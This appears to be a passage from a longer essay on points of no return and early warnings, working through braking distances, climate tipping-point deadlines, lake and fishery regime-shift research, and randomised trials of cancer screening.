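A system passes the point of no return for avoiding harm when it leaves the viability kernel, which can happen while it is still in a desirable state. Kittel and colleagues illustrate this with ducklings on a river, where part of the water is safe and part is full of predators. The ducklings are safe in the nest without doing anything, and in the calm water nearby as long as they keep swimming against the current. Once the current above a waterfall has caught them, they may still be in safe water, but they can't stay there and they can't swim back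 up after the drop.

A system that leaves the kernel can no longer avoid harm, but from some states it can still return to the desirable region. Kittel and colleagues use the word "trench" for the states from which it can never return. The last moment for avoiding harm can therefore come long before the last moment for recovering from it. A warning that arrives between the two is too late to prevent the harm, but it may determine whether the system recovers.

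Some deadlines also force a choice between two goods. In what the paper calls a lake, the ducklings can stay in safe water forever if they never stop swimming, but they can reach the nest only by passing through the predators. In some lakes they can take as long as they like to decide, while in others they have a limited time before the current leaves them no choice. They can't learn from a warning about such a deadline which choice is better, because that depends on how much they would endure now to be able to stop swimming later.

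The commenter's nets fit this framework well. Giving the actor another control can enlarge the viability kernel but cannot shrink it, because every plan that worked before is still available. The point of no return also depends on which harms the actor is trying to avoid. Kittel and colleagues use a simple model of the world economy with two limits, a maximum for carbon in the atmosphere and a minimum for yearly economic output. From some states, a society might be able to respect either limit indefinitely but not both. If it insists on both, its point of no return may come sooner.

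The definition, though, requires only that some choice of controls would work, even if nobody knows which one. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post took this to its limit, arguing that there is basically no point of no return because people always "could" sit down and type out the source code of a safe AI. But people can't use that option if they don't know what to type, so the list of controls has to be limited to things that the actor could find and carry out in time.

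### The braking distance

A car is simple enough for the boundary to be worked out by hand. Take a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and suppose that it can brake at 8 m/s². If it travels for a reaction time r before the brakes bite, the distance it needs to stop is

v × r + v² / (2a).

With no reaction time, the car needs 900 / 16 = 56 metres to stop. An automatic system that reacts in 0.3 seconds adds 9 metres, and a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds adds 45. On a wet road that halves the deceleration to 4 m/s², the braking distance doubles.

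| Who brakes | Reaction time | Distance needed, dry road | Latest warning, dry road | Distance needed, wet road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could react faster | 0 s | 56 m | 1.9 s before impact | 113 m |
| Automatic system | 0.3 s | 65 m | 2.2 s before impact | 122 m |
| Driver | 1.5 s | 101 m | 3.4 s before impact | 158 m |

The times in the table show how long remains before impact if the speed doesn't change. The driver needs the warning 1.2 seconds earlier than the automatic system does, and in general, the last useful warning comes earlier for anyone or anything slower to act. The collision-warning system described near the beginning gave 2.8 seconds' notice on average, which at this speed is 84 metres. With that much notice, the automatic system would stop with nearly 19 metres to spare, but the driver would hit the obstacle at about 60 km/h.

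In robotics, an inevitable collision state is one from which every possible manoeuvre ends in a crash. At 40 metres, the car is in such a state if it can only brake, but not if it can also steer into a clear next lane. If it can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², it can shift 2 metres to the side in about 0.9 seconds, during which it travels 27 metres, and miss the obstacle.

The table also shows how a careful driver could miss the point of no return, much as the flight crew did with the headwind. A driver who doesn't realise the road is wet will think the last place to brake is at 101 metres, when it is 56 metres further back.

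### Emergency as a ratio

Climate scientists have applied the same comparison of times to the whole planet. In 2019 Lenton, Rockström and colleagues, in *Climate tipping points*, proposed a formula for how serious an emergency is:

E = p × D × τ / T.

Insurers define risk as p × D, where p is the probability of a bad outcome and D is the damage it would do. Urgency is τ / T, where τ is the reaction time to an alert and T is the time left to intervene. In the paper's words, "we have lost control" if τ / T exceeds 1, because the reaction then takes longer than the time available.

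Lenton and colleagues think this may already have happened, because the time left to prevent tipping may have shrunk towards zero, while reaching net zero emissions will take at least 30 years. They add, however, that people may still have some control over how fast the damage builds up.

The rule that control is lost when τ / T exceeds 1 holds for a response that has no effect until it is complete, such as a flood wall, which doesn't protect against a flood while it has a gap. The rule is too strict for a response that starts to work immediately. If the car begins to brake 60 metres from the obstacle, it is 2 seconds from impact at its present speed and needs 3.75 seconds to stop. The ratio is almost 1.9, but the car stops in time because it takes longer to cover the distance as it slows. For a response that reduces the danger at a steady rate from the start, the critical ratio is 2.

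Cutting emissions is a response of this kind. Lenton and colleagues put the remaining budget for a 50:50 chance of staying within 1.5°C at about 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, when the world was emitting a little over 40 billion a year. At a constant 40 billion a year, the budget would last 12.5 years. If emissions instead fell evenly to zero over 20 years, they would total 400 billion tonnes and stay within the budget, even though 20 / 12.5 is well above 1. If the same fall took 30 years, they would total 600 billion and exceed it.

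The budget is a simpler matter than tipping points, though, and the claim about lost control concerns tipping points. If the time left really is close to zero, the ratio is enormous whichever critical value one uses. So the claim depends almost entirely on the estimate of T, and T is uncertain and differs from one system to another. Lenton and colleagues report that part of West Antarctica may already have tipped. For the Amazon, they cite estimates that the forest would tip after losing somewhere between 20% and 40% of its cover, and say that it had lost about 17% since 1970. At that average rate, and ignoring the effects of warming, it would reach 20% in about nine years and 40% in about 66. A response that took 30 years would be hopelessly late by one estimate and early by the other. (Some systems can also cross a threshold briefly without tipping.)

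The formula can also mislead anyone who uses it to decide where to put effort. E is a reasonable measure of how alarmed people should be, but not of how much they can still do, because it keeps rising after it is too late to act. In the storm example, where the risk was 0.2 × 100 = 20, suppose that evacuating the town takes six hours. E is 10 with twelve hours left and 20 with six hours left. With one hour left it is 120, although by then nobody can complete the evacuation.

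The proviso about the rate of damage therefore matters more than its place at the end of the argument might suggest. Lenton and colleagues say that the world may already be committed to something like 10 metres of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets. This could take ten thousand years at 1.5°C of warming, but less than a thousand above 2°C. Spread evenly, the sea would rise 10 centimetres a century in the first case and at least a metre a century in the second. It may be too late to stop the ice sheets from melting but not too late to stop them from melting within a thousand years, and the speed is what matters to people who live on a coast and might have to resettle.

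### Deadlines for cutting emissions

Some researchers have tried to calculate the date of a point of no return. Van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *On determining the point of no return in climate change*, observed that there was no good quantitative measure of when it becomes too late to start reducing emissions. Like viability theory, their definition uses a set of desirable climate states and a set of control options, such as emission cuts.

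Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *The point of no return for climate action*, calculated the latest year in which governments could start to act and still keep warming below a chosen limit in 2100 with a chosen probability. They found that the deadline was 2035 for a limit of 2°C, and that it had already passed for 1.5°C unless governments took radical action. The deadline depends on the temperature limit, how fast emissions fall once cuts begin, how much risk of failure people will accept, and whether people can later remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air.

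The budget arithmetic shows roughly how speed and risk shift such a date. Suppose the true budget is equally likely to lie anywhere between 300 and 700 billion tonnes, and that emissions stay at 40 billion tonnes a year until cuts begin, then fall by the same amount each year until they reach zero. A cut that lasts N years uses up 20 × N billion tonnes, so the latest starting date, in years from now, is the budget in billions of tonnes divided by 40, minus N / 2.

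| Length of the cut | For a 75% chance of staying within the budget | For a 50% chance | For a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 years from now | 7.5 years from now | 10 years from now |
| 20 years | Now | 2.5 years from now | 5 years from now |
| 30 years | 5 years ago | 2.5 years ago | Now |

The odds here are invented and the model is much cruder than the published one, but a better model would show the same pattern. With the same climate and the same emissions, the point of no return falls anywhere from five years ago to ten years from now. The date depends on the choice of row, which is a judgement about politics and engineering, and the choice of column, which is a decision about how much danger to accept, so two governments could agree on all the science and still disagree about whether it is too late.

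Aengenheyster and colleagues say that their dates are robust, with uncertainties of at most a few years. Those uncertainties seem to apply to a given policy and level of acceptable risk, because changing one assumption about policy moves the date further. If people remove substantial amounts of carbon dioxide from the air towards the end of the century, the deadline for 2°C moves from 2035 to 2042, and the one for 1.5°C moves to 2026.

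Those extra seven years differ from the time gained by planning a faster cut, because a government will find out within a few years whether it is cutting fast enough. If it waits until 2042 instead, it is relying on machines or forests that must work decades later. If they fail, the deadline will turn out to have been 2035, and nobody will know until long after it has passed.

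## Thresholds and recovery in models and lake experiments

Governments chose the limits behind the climate deadlines, such as 2°C. In a lake or a fishery, the limit that matters is often a tipping point, and usually nobody knows where it is. Ecologists have therefore looked for signs that a system is getting close to one, and they want to know whether those signs appear early enough for people to act.

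### Why a system slows down before it tips

Some lakes can be either clear or murky. When a storm washes soil into such a lake, algae multiply for a while, and then the water clears. If farms send a little more fertiliser into the lake each year, the water takes longer to clear after each storm. Ecologists call this critical slowing down.

A short equation shows why it happens. Let x be the health of the system, and let m be its margin, meaning how far the pressure on it is below the tipping point. With time in years, suppose that

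dx/dt = m − x².

While the margin m is positive, x settles at √m. A second balance point, at −√m, is unstable, and if a shock pushes x below it, x keeps falling. Small disturbances around the healthy state die away at a rate of 2√m. If m shrinks from 1 to 0.01, that rate drops from 2 to 0.2, so the system takes ten times as long to recover, and the unstable point is ten times closer. When m reaches zero, the two balance points meet and vanish, and x falls even without a shock. Mathematicians call this a fold bifurcation, and it is the kind of tipping that ecologists most often have in mind, according to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026).

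Nobody can measure m directly, but people can take daily readings. Suppose a fixed share ρ of each day's disturbance remains the next day, and the weather adds a new random disturbance of the same typical size every day. The correlation between one day's reading and the next (the autocorrelation) then equals ρ, and the variance of the readings is 1 / (1 − ρ²) times the variance of the new disturbances.

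| Share of a disturbance left after one day | Days until half of it has gone | Variance of the readings, in multiples of the shocks' variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

The weather is equally rough in every row. Successive readings become more alike because the lake hasn't recovered from one disturbance when the next arrives, and they vary more widely because the effects of the disturbances accumulate. The variance rises most at the end, growing almost fivefold between the third and fourth rows after roughly doubling between the first and second.

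The earlier, smaller changes are hard to detect. If the true share of a disturbance that remains after one day is 0.8, 100 daily readings will typically give an estimate between 0.68 and 0.92. A disturbance would halve in less than two days at 0.68, but take more than eight at 0.92.

Some systems also tip without slowing down. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes list three ways this can happen: a run of random shocks can tip a system that is still far from its threshold, conditions can change faster than the system can follow, or a single external shock can tip it. In some models, recovery instead gets faster as tipping approaches, and both variance and autocorrelation fall. This happens when a slow change narrows the range of states from which the system recovers without weakening the pull back to its resting point.

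Slowing down can also produce false alarms, because it can come before a smooth change that is easy to reverse. The review calls the rising statistics necessary but not sufficient for an approaching transition. Given the exceptions it lists, they can be necessary only when a system approaches a fold slowly, and someone watching a real lake may not know whether the lake is doing that.

### A fishery with a fast remedy and a slow one

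Even a reliable signal may arrive too late. Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009) tested this in *Turning back from the brink* with a model of a sport fishery, using northern Wisconsin as their example. In the model, as Environmental Research Web (2009) described it, large fish eat smaller fish, and the smaller fish eat the young of the large ones. While large fish are plentiful, they keep the small fish down and their own young survive. If the number of large fish drops too far, the small fish multiply and eat the young, and the large fish can't recover. The lake therefore has two possible self-sustaining regimes.

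People can push the model lake from one regime to the other either by catching too many of the large fish or by building houses along the shore and clearing the trees. Trees that fall into the water give fish food and somewhere to hide. Carpenter compared this to "a room with a refrigerator" in EPOnline's *Does Nature Have Leading Indicators of Disaster?* (2009).

The two pressures do similar damage but take very different amounts of time to undo. A limit on fishing works quickly, and Biggs and her co-authors found that managers who used one could wait until the shift was under way and still prevent it. Managers who relied on restoring the shoreline had to start well before the shift because, as Carpenter explained, trees take too long to grow.

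Large increases in the warning statistics appeared only once the shift had begun, which was often too late to avert it. The warning usually comes too late for a gradual remedy to work. According to *Turning back from the brink* (2010), a summary from the Stockholm Resilience Centre, where Biggs worked, the indicators can help to avert a shift only if the pressure can drop rapidly and managers act as soon as the indicators rise.

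Carpenter's account to EPOnline sounds more hopeful. In it, the indicators were detectable before the lake's food web broke down in both cases, and only the speed of the remedy differed. The two accounts are consistent if the statistics rise slightly beforehand and steeply afterwards, as in the table above. A manager then has to choose between acting on a small rise that may be chance and waiting for a large one that may come too late.

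Waiting doesn't necessarily make a warning signal clearer. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown*, Brock and Carpenter (2012) found in simulations that their indicators generally rose before a transition, but the uncertainty around them became large as the transition approached.

One response is to look for better statistics. Contamin and Ellison (2009) tried six on a model of a lake filling with nutrients, and at first got the best advance warning from one based on rapid fluctuations in the data. Biggs and colleagues wanted researchers to work out the critical level of an indicator, at which managers should act, instead of testing whether the indicator had changed. That level would be a trigger point, like the ridge where a wildfire's arrival is the signal to evacuate. They also argued that societies need faster ways of responding. The model supports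 this, because with the slow remedy most of the response time passes after everyone has agreed what to do, while the trees grow.

### Past the tipping point and still able to turn back

The managers in the fishery model could wait for the shift to start and still stop it because a system that passes a tipping point takes time to reach its other state. In *Time-Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2019) distinguish the "breaking time", when the pressure passes the level at which the healthy state disappears, from the later "point of no return". Until the point of no return, people can still save the system by reversing the conditions quickly.

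They work with an equation like the one above, in which the pressure rises at a steady rate V. The time between the two moments is

2.338 × (λV)^(−1/3),

where λ is a constant that depends on how strongly the pressure acts on the system. In the equation above, λ is 1. If the margin shrinks by 0.01 a year, the point of no return comes 10.9 years after the tipping point. If it shrinks ten times more slowly, the gap is 23.4 years.

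So a slower change leaves more time but less room to overshoot the tipping point. When the last chance disappears, the pressure is 0.109 past the tipping point in the fast case and only 0.023 past it in the slow case. To tell whether it is too late, you need to know both how far past the tipping point the pressure is and how long it has been there.

These are the latest possible deadlines, because they assume a remedy that works at once and can be as strong as necessary. A weaker remedy, like a weaker net, has an earlier deadline. Solving the equation for remedies that reduce the pressure gradually gives the following deadlines when the margin had been shrinking by 0.01 a year.

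| How fast the pressure falls once the remedy starts | Latest start, after the tipping point |
|---|---|
| Ten times more slowly than it rose | 1.7 years |
| As fast as it rose | 4.7 years |
| Ten times faster than it rose | 7.8 years |
| At once, and as far as necessary | 10.9 years |

In the second row, the pressure stays above the tipping point for about nine and a half years in all, and the system still recovers. Climate scientists call such a temporary excess an overshoot. Whether an overshoot is safe depends on how large it gets and how long it lasts.

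Even the slowest remedy in the table can start a little late, whereas Biggs and colleagues found that a slow one had to start well before the shift. One likely reason is that the table assumes the pressure begins to fall on the day the remedy starts. Trees planted beside a lake do little for the fish until they are big enough to fall in. If the pressure kept rising for 30 years after planting and then fell at the slowest rate in the table, someone would have to plant the trees about 28 years before the tipping point, so a statistic that jumps only once the shift has begun would come too late to help.

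If x responds ten times more slowly to the same rise in pressure, the longest possible gap grows from 11 years to 50, and a remedy that works as fast as the pressure rose can start up to 22 years late rather than 4.7. This is why people may still be able to turn back decades after a large, slow system has passed its tipping point.

They may not notice that they need to, though. In the original, faster example, the deadline for the second remedy in the table comes 4.7 years after the tipping point. x falls by 0.16 in those years, only a little more than the fall of about 0.10 in the 4.7 years before the tipping point. Over the next 4.3 years it falls by 0.5. Anyone who waits for an obvious collapse before using that remedy will miss the deadline, and in a slower system they would have even longer to get used to the decline. The equation also leaves out random shocks, so one bad year could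 shorten the time that remains.

Recovery may still be possible after the point of no return for preventing a shift, but it takes much more effort. *Time scale of resilience loss* (Batt, Eason and Garmestani, 2019) models a deep lake that receives phosphorus from the surrounding land. The lake can only be clear below about 0.52 grams per square metre a year, and only murky above about 1.00. Between those levels it can be either, depending on its past, which ecologists call hysteresis. A clear lake receiving 0.99 grams therefore stays clear if the input doesn't rise, while a lake that has gone murky at 1.01 grams needs a cut of almost half before clear water is certain to return.

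Recovery is also extremely slow. While the lake is clear, phosphorus sinks and builds up in the mud, and once the water is murky, the mud releases it again. The model's equations imply that a lake that has just tipped at the upper threshold stays murky for more than three centuries, even if no more phosphorus ever flows in. A warning that arrives just after the shift could still start a recovery, but the lake would not clear within the lifetime of anyone who heard it. An extra remedy, such as dredging the mud, might speed up the recovery, though the model doesn't include one.

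### Fertilising a lake and stopping in time

In the summer of 2015, researchers fertilised Peter Lake, in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, to push it towards an algal bloom, watched for a warning and stopped adding fertiliser when one came. According to Batt and colleagues, Peter Lake and neighbouring Paul Lake were one hourglass-shaped lake until an earth dike divided it for experiments like this one. Peter covers 2.7 hectares and Paul 1.7. Water flows from Paul into Peter, so fertiliser added to Peter doesn't reach Paul.

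From 1 June the researchers added phosphorus and nitrogen to Peter Lake every day. The daily dose of phosphorus was 3 milligrams per square metre, or about 80 grams for the whole lake. Paul Lake, which has the same weather, got no fertiliser, so a change that appeared only in Peter was probably due to the fertiliser. Floating sensors in both lakes measured the glow of chlorophyll, a sign of algae, every five minutes.

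Pace and colleagues, who reported the experiment in 2017, stopped fertilising Peter Lake on 29 June because the warning statistics had risen to levels they had set in advance. By then they had added a little over 2 kilograms of phosphorus in four weeks. Algae in Peter Lake then declined quickly until the lake resembled its unfertilised neighbour, Paul Lake, while a third lake, which continued to receive fertiliser, had a large bloom. The third lake was needed for comparison because a bloom in Peter Lake might have faded by itself, and Paul Lake could not show what would have happened if the fertiliser had continued.

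Batt and colleagues reanalysed the sensor data to test whether the warning depended on how often people measured. They recalculated the autocorrelation at different time scales and found much the same pattern, with the gap between the two lakes widening sharply as the fertiliser took effect. They concluded that a monitoring programme may not need to choose its sampling interval very carefully, which is useful for anyone who can't take a reading every five minutes.

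The experiment shows that a warning from these statistics can arrive early enough for action to help, but the conditions were nearly ideal. The people reading the sensors also controlled the fertiliser, so they could stop adding it the next day without anyone else's agreement. The manager of an ordinary lake may have to persuade hundreds of farmers, and phosphorus already in the soil can keep washing in after they agree. The manager is also unlikely to have a matching lake nearby for comparison.

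The kind of change also favoured success. Batt and colleagues point out that the bloom resembles a transition from a steady state to repeated swings, rather than the flip between clear and murky water in their deep-lake model. Four weeks of fertiliser was also too short to build up the phosphorus that collects in mud over decades. Reversing a bloom in one small lake doesn't show that the same warning would save a lake that has been collecting phosphorus for fifty years, let alone a fishery or a forest. One success also can't show how often the method would miss a shift or raise a false alarm.

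*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an earlier, longer experiment in which Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake full of small fish over three years, again with a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the new food web was fully in place, but the food web was already reorganising by then. The signals could have come before or after the point of no return, depending on how fast someone could remove the added fish. The researchers didn't try removing them because they wanted the shift to happen.

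### Lakes where nobody controlled the pressure

Records from ordinary monitoring are less encouraging. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) collected long plankton records from nine lakes, including Windermere in England, Kinneret in Israel and Kasumigaura in Japan. They examined what kind of change each lake had gone through, then tested whether the warning statistics would have predicted it.

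The researchers classed a change as a critical transition, the kind that slowing down should precede, only if the plankton changed abruptly both over time and in relation to temperature and nutrients, and the data showed two distinct states. They assessed plant and animal plankton separately in each lake and found only four critical transitions out of a possible eighteen. These results didn't match earlier research especially well, since it had reported a regime shift in Lake Mendota, which didn't qualify, and none in Lake Monona, which did. One group of plankton could also undergo a critical transition while the other group in the same lake did not.

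The researchers then tested the warning methods on 44 records that led up to a critical transition and 242 that didn't. Most of the indicators did no better than chance. Those that combined several species did slightly better than those that used one, and a machine-learning model trained to recognise tipping did poorly. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers removed trends and seasonal cycles from the data. They had picked the treatments that gave the most correct predictions for the lakes that tipped, so a manager who had to choose one without knowing the outcome might well do worse.

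This probably doesn't contradict the Peter Lake experiment, because the experimenters knew what was pushing the lake and had thousands of readings and a neighbouring lake for comparison. The monitoring records, by contrast, ran for a median of 17 years before the change. With 17 yearly readings and a true autocorrelation of 0.8, the typical margin of error is about 0.3 either way, which is too wide to detect the rise that the method depends on. Monthly readings help, but they add seasonal variation. O'Brien and colleagues conclude more broadly that ecologists should stop concentrating on critical transitions and look for ways to detect a loss of resilience that don't assume one. Their records don't establish how common such transitions are in other ecosystems, but they do show that we shouldn't assume the statistics would have risen before an abrupt change in a lake.

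In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) ask when these statistics can predict that a system will tip within a stated time. Their method uses the fact that, for a fold under steadily rising pressure, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the tipping point. In the equation at the start of this section, with a margin that shrinks by 0.01 a year, the squared rate is about 0.8 twenty years before the tipping point and 0.4 ten years before, so extending the line to zero gives the right date.

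They tested the method on simulated systems in which the pressure either levelled off safely or continued past the tipping point, comparing 100 runs that tipped with 100 that didn't. The method could predict well when the pressure moved in only one direction. They argue that a prediction can be skilful only if the pressure changes slowly compared with the system's own movements, the random noise is small, the data allow a reliable estimate of stability, and the trend continues for as long as the forecast covers. A long, tidy past trend doesn't guarantee that it will continue for that long.

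A trend towards a tipping point may not continue, for three reasons. The pressure on the system may change direction. The system may still be too far from the tipping point for a straight-line extrapolation to apply. Or a different part of the system may become the slowest to recover, in which case the earlier measurements tracked the wrong part. The first reason makes warnings hard to judge afterwards. If a government hears that a lake will tip in ten years and cuts the pollution, and the lake doesn't tip, the forecast looks like a false alarm even though it may have prompted the cuts that saved the lake.

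The lead time can be much shorter when one system tips another. Suppose that two centuries of slow warming cause an ocean current to collapse over fifty years, and that the collapse dries out a forest that can die within five. Measurements of the current might show it weakening for a long time. But the forest is under little strain until the current starts to fail, so its own warning may cover only part of those fifty years. A forest manager could therefore get earlier warning by monitoring the current than by monitoring the forest. Ashwin and colleagues found in simulations that warnings for the faster system came on the time scale of the slower system's collapse, even though the original pressure had been building for far longer. In some cases, the second tipping remained very hard to predict.

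### When no warning sounds

A warning system also affects what people do when it has issued no warning. Diekert, Heyen and colleagues studied this in *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* (2025), which Diekert's university, Augsburg, has summarised. In their model, people choose how much to take from a system, such as a fishery, whose tipping point is unknown. A scientific agency monitors the system, calculates an indicator that rises as the tipping point approaches, and sends a warning if the indicator passes a trigger value.

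A warning system makes people more cautious at first. If no warning comes, they reasonably conclude that the tipping point is probably not close, and may then take more. The total risk of tipping can then be higher than it would have been without the system.

A made-up example shows how this can happen even when everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose that a larger catch has an 80% chance of bringing in an extra 10 units and a 20% chance of tipping the fishery, which would lose 100. Without a warning system, raising the catch has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the fishers don't raise it, and the risk of tipping is zero. Now suppose that a trial lets the agency detect the danger 90% of the time, with no false alarms. If the agency gives no warning, the chance of danger is only about 2.4%, and the fishers should raise the catch. Their expected gain is now 0.8 × 10 − 0.02 × 100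 = 6, but they tip the fishery in the 2% of cases where the danger was real and the agency missed it.

The fishers are better off on average, but the fishery is more likely to collapse. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the 100 units cover everything people would lose, including losses to those who don't share in the catch.

The agency can balance expected gain against the risk of collapse by moving the trigger. A more sensitive trigger, which catches 99% of dangers but raises a false alarm in half of the safe cases, cuts the risk of collapse from 2% to 0.2% and the expected gain from 6 to 3.8. Diekert and colleagues find a similar trade-off in their model. They conclude that the trigger should lie between the value that maximises economic gain and the one that minimises risk, with its exact position depending on the decision-makers' preferences.

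The model ties tipping directly to how much people take, whereas in many real systems other causes that nobody controls also contribute. It also assumes that people know how good the warning system is, but the results from the nine lakes suggest that a manager could easily overrate an indicator. Suppose the fishers believe the agency detects 90% of dangers when it detects only half. They will still raise the catch whenever the agency gives no warning, but the risk of collapse is now 10%, and their expected result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −2. They would have done better with no warning system, because then they would have left the catch unchanged.

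## Medical trials of earlier detection

The researchers at Peter Lake needed other lakes to show that stopping the fertiliser had made a difference. Medical researchers can make the same kind of comparison with thousands of people, by offering a test to some, chosen at random, and counting the deaths in each group. The test serves as the warning. Doctors call it screening when they test people who feel well for a disease, in the hope that treatment will work better if it starts sooner.

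### The critical point

That hope depends on what the epidemiologist G. B. Hutchison, in 1960, called the critical point, which is the stage of a disease after which treatment works less well. As Stanley explains in *Inherent dangers in radiologic screening*, screening has to find the disease before then. Take a woman whose tumour first becomes visible on a scan when she is 58, and whose symptoms would send her to a doctor at 63. The critical point could fall in any of three places:

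- At 56, before any scan could have found the tumour. Screening can't help her.
- At 61. A scan at 60 finds the tumour in time, but a doctor who waits for symptoms doesn't.
- At 64. Treatment at 63 works as well as treatment at 60, so the scan only makes her a patient for three years longer.

The value of information also applies to screening patients. According to an early list of screening principles quoted in *Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization’s Public Health Paper-34*, correctly finding a case is more valuable the more early detection improves the patient's chance of cure.

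The critical point is often less final than a point of no return, because treatment that starts after it may still add years or ease pain. A disease can also have one critical point for a cure and a later one for extending life.

Even when the critical point falls between the first possible detection and the first symptoms, the test has to take place before the critical point. Knox, in *Ages and frequencies for cervical cancer screening*, divides the course of a fatal cancer into the interval from becoming detectable to becoming incurable and the interval from then until death. If the first interval lasts A years and women have a perfect test every s years, the test will find A / s of the cancers in time, or all of them if A is longer than s. If the first interval is three years, a yearly test finds every cancer in time and a test every five years finds 60%. If it is six months, a yearly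 test finds only half.

Treatment also has to start before the interval ends. If two months pass between the test and the operation, the usable interval shrinks from six months to four, and the yearly test helps only a third of the women. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* (2026) describes such delays as very unlikely to cancel out the benefit of an earlier diagnosis, but recommends that screening programmes monitor them.

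### Why survival after diagnosis misleads

Suppose the woman's critical point came at 56 and she will die at 65 whatever anyone does. If her doctor diagnoses the cancer from her symptoms at 63, she survives for two years after the diagnosis. If a scan finds it at 60, she survives for five. The scan more than doubles her survival time after diagnosis without lengthening her life.

Doctors call this lead-time bias. The lead time is the three years by which the scan brought the diagnosis forward, not the time between diagnosis and death. The bias can greatly change published survival figures. If a hundred women like her were diagnosed at 63, none would be alive four years later, but if they were diagnosed at 60, all of them would be.

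Survival is an unreliable way to judge earlier detection because it is counted from diagnosis. *Heuriskance*, a proposal for finding pancreatic cancer sooner, aims first to improve survival and eventually to reduce deaths, and it treats four months as the smallest useful head start. Finding every such cancer four months sooner would add four months to average survival even if treatment worked no better.

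Screening is also more likely to find slow-growing tumours than fast-growing ones, because slow ones remain detectable for longer without causing symptoms. If 100 slow tumours and 100 fast ones become detectable each year, and the slow ones stay symptomless for four years and the fast ones for six months, then on any given day there are 400 slow tumours and 50 fast ones to find. If every patient with a slow tumour lives and every patient with a fast one dies, 89% of the patients found by a single round of screening will survive, compared with 50% of all patients, even if the screening saves nobody.

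In 1985, Japan began testing babies at six months for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer of nerve cells. Testing Treatments' *Earlier is not necessarily better* (2015) reports that the programme diagnosed 337 infants in its first three years, of whom 97% were alive in 1990. Twenty years after testing began, there was still no evidence that it had reduced deaths from the disease. The tests tended to find slow-growing tumours. Some neuroblastomas also disappear without treatment, so some of the babies may have had treatment they didn't need.

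Randomised trials avoid these problems if researchers measure time from the day each person is randomly assigned to a group, and count deaths from the disease among everyone in each group, not just those diagnosed. An earlier diagnosis then improves the result only if it postpones or prevents a death.

### Ovarian cancer

Ovarian cancer looked like a good candidate for screening. More than 90% of women survive if doctors find it at stage I, when it is still confined to the ovaries or fallopian tubes, but five-year survival is 27% at stage III and 13% at stage IV. Most women learn they have it at stage III or IV.

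*Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up in the UK* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of UKCTOCS, the largest trial of whether earlier detection would save lives. Between 2001 and 2005 the researchers recruited 202,638 postmenopausal women aged 50 to 74. A computer assigned a quarter of them to a yearly blood test, with an ultrasound scan if the level of a protein called CA125 rose suspiciously. Another quarter were assigned to a yearly ultrasound scan, and half to no screening. Screening ended in 2011, and the researchers followed the women until June 2020, for a median of 16.3 years.

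| Group | Women analysed | Cancers | Stage I cancers | Deaths from the disease | Deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test, then scan | 50,625 | 522 | 155 | 296 | 585 |
| Ultrasound scan | 50,623 | 517 | 121 | 291 | 575 |
| No screening | 101,314 | 1,016 | 212 | 619 | 611 |

The blood test led to earlier diagnoses. Stage I cancers were 47% more common in the blood-test group than in the unscreened group, and stage IV cancers were 24.5% less common. But neither kind of screening significantly reduced deaths. Ultrasound did not change the stage at diagnosis, yet the ultrasound group had slightly fewer deaths than the blood-test group, so differences of this size are probably due to chance.

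One possible explanation is that these cancers had already passed their critical point when the test found them. Menon and colleagues think something similar is probable, because 14.8% of the women with stage I cancer in the blood-test group died of it, compared with 9.4% in the unscreened group. The cancers that screening caught at stage I instead of later seem to have been more dangerous than those usually found at that stage. The numbers of deaths are small (23 in the blood-test group and 20 in the unscreened group), but they are a reason not to treat an early stage as proof that the critical point is still ahead.

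Another explanation is that the test moved too few women to an earlier-stage diagnosis. The unscreened group was twice as large as the blood-test group, so half its total, 359 late-stage cancers, is roughly what to expect without screening. The blood-test group had 320, or 39 fewer. Late-stage cancer killed 79% of the unscreened women who had it. Even if all 39 women had become as likely to survive as an ordinary stage I patient, screening would have prevented only about 27 of 310 deaths, or 9%. The trial's estimate for the blood test was 4% fewer deaths, with a margin of error from 17% fewer to 10% more. This makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

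The trial's design and the medicine of the time may also have mattered:

- Of the 522 cancers in the blood-test group, 225 appeared more than a year after screening had stopped, and their inclusion may have diluted any benefit. Menon and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because similarly long follow-up didn't hide the benefit in a European trial of prostate screening.
- Doctors could have reduced the delay between an abnormal test and a diagnosis. They could also have acted sooner when CA125 was rising but the scan looked normal, because most of the aggressive tumours at stage I are probably only 0.4 to 1.3 centimetres across and hard to see.
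- Most of the women whose cancers screening found had treatment before wider surgery and targeted drugs became common.

A better treatment can move the critical point later. A test that failed in 2005 could then save lives if the critical point now comes after the test finds the cancer, but nobody needs the test if the critical point also comes after the first symptoms.

### Lung cancer

Lung screening has failed in some trials and succeeded in others. Menon and colleagues describe four early randomised trials in which a larger share of the cancers in the screened groups were early-stage, but those groups had no fewer late-stage cancers or deaths. The extra cancers found by screening were mostly slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed anyone, a problem doctors call overdiagnosis. Overdiagnosis probably doesn't explain the ovarian result, because neither screened group in that trial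 had significantly more cancers than the unscreened group.

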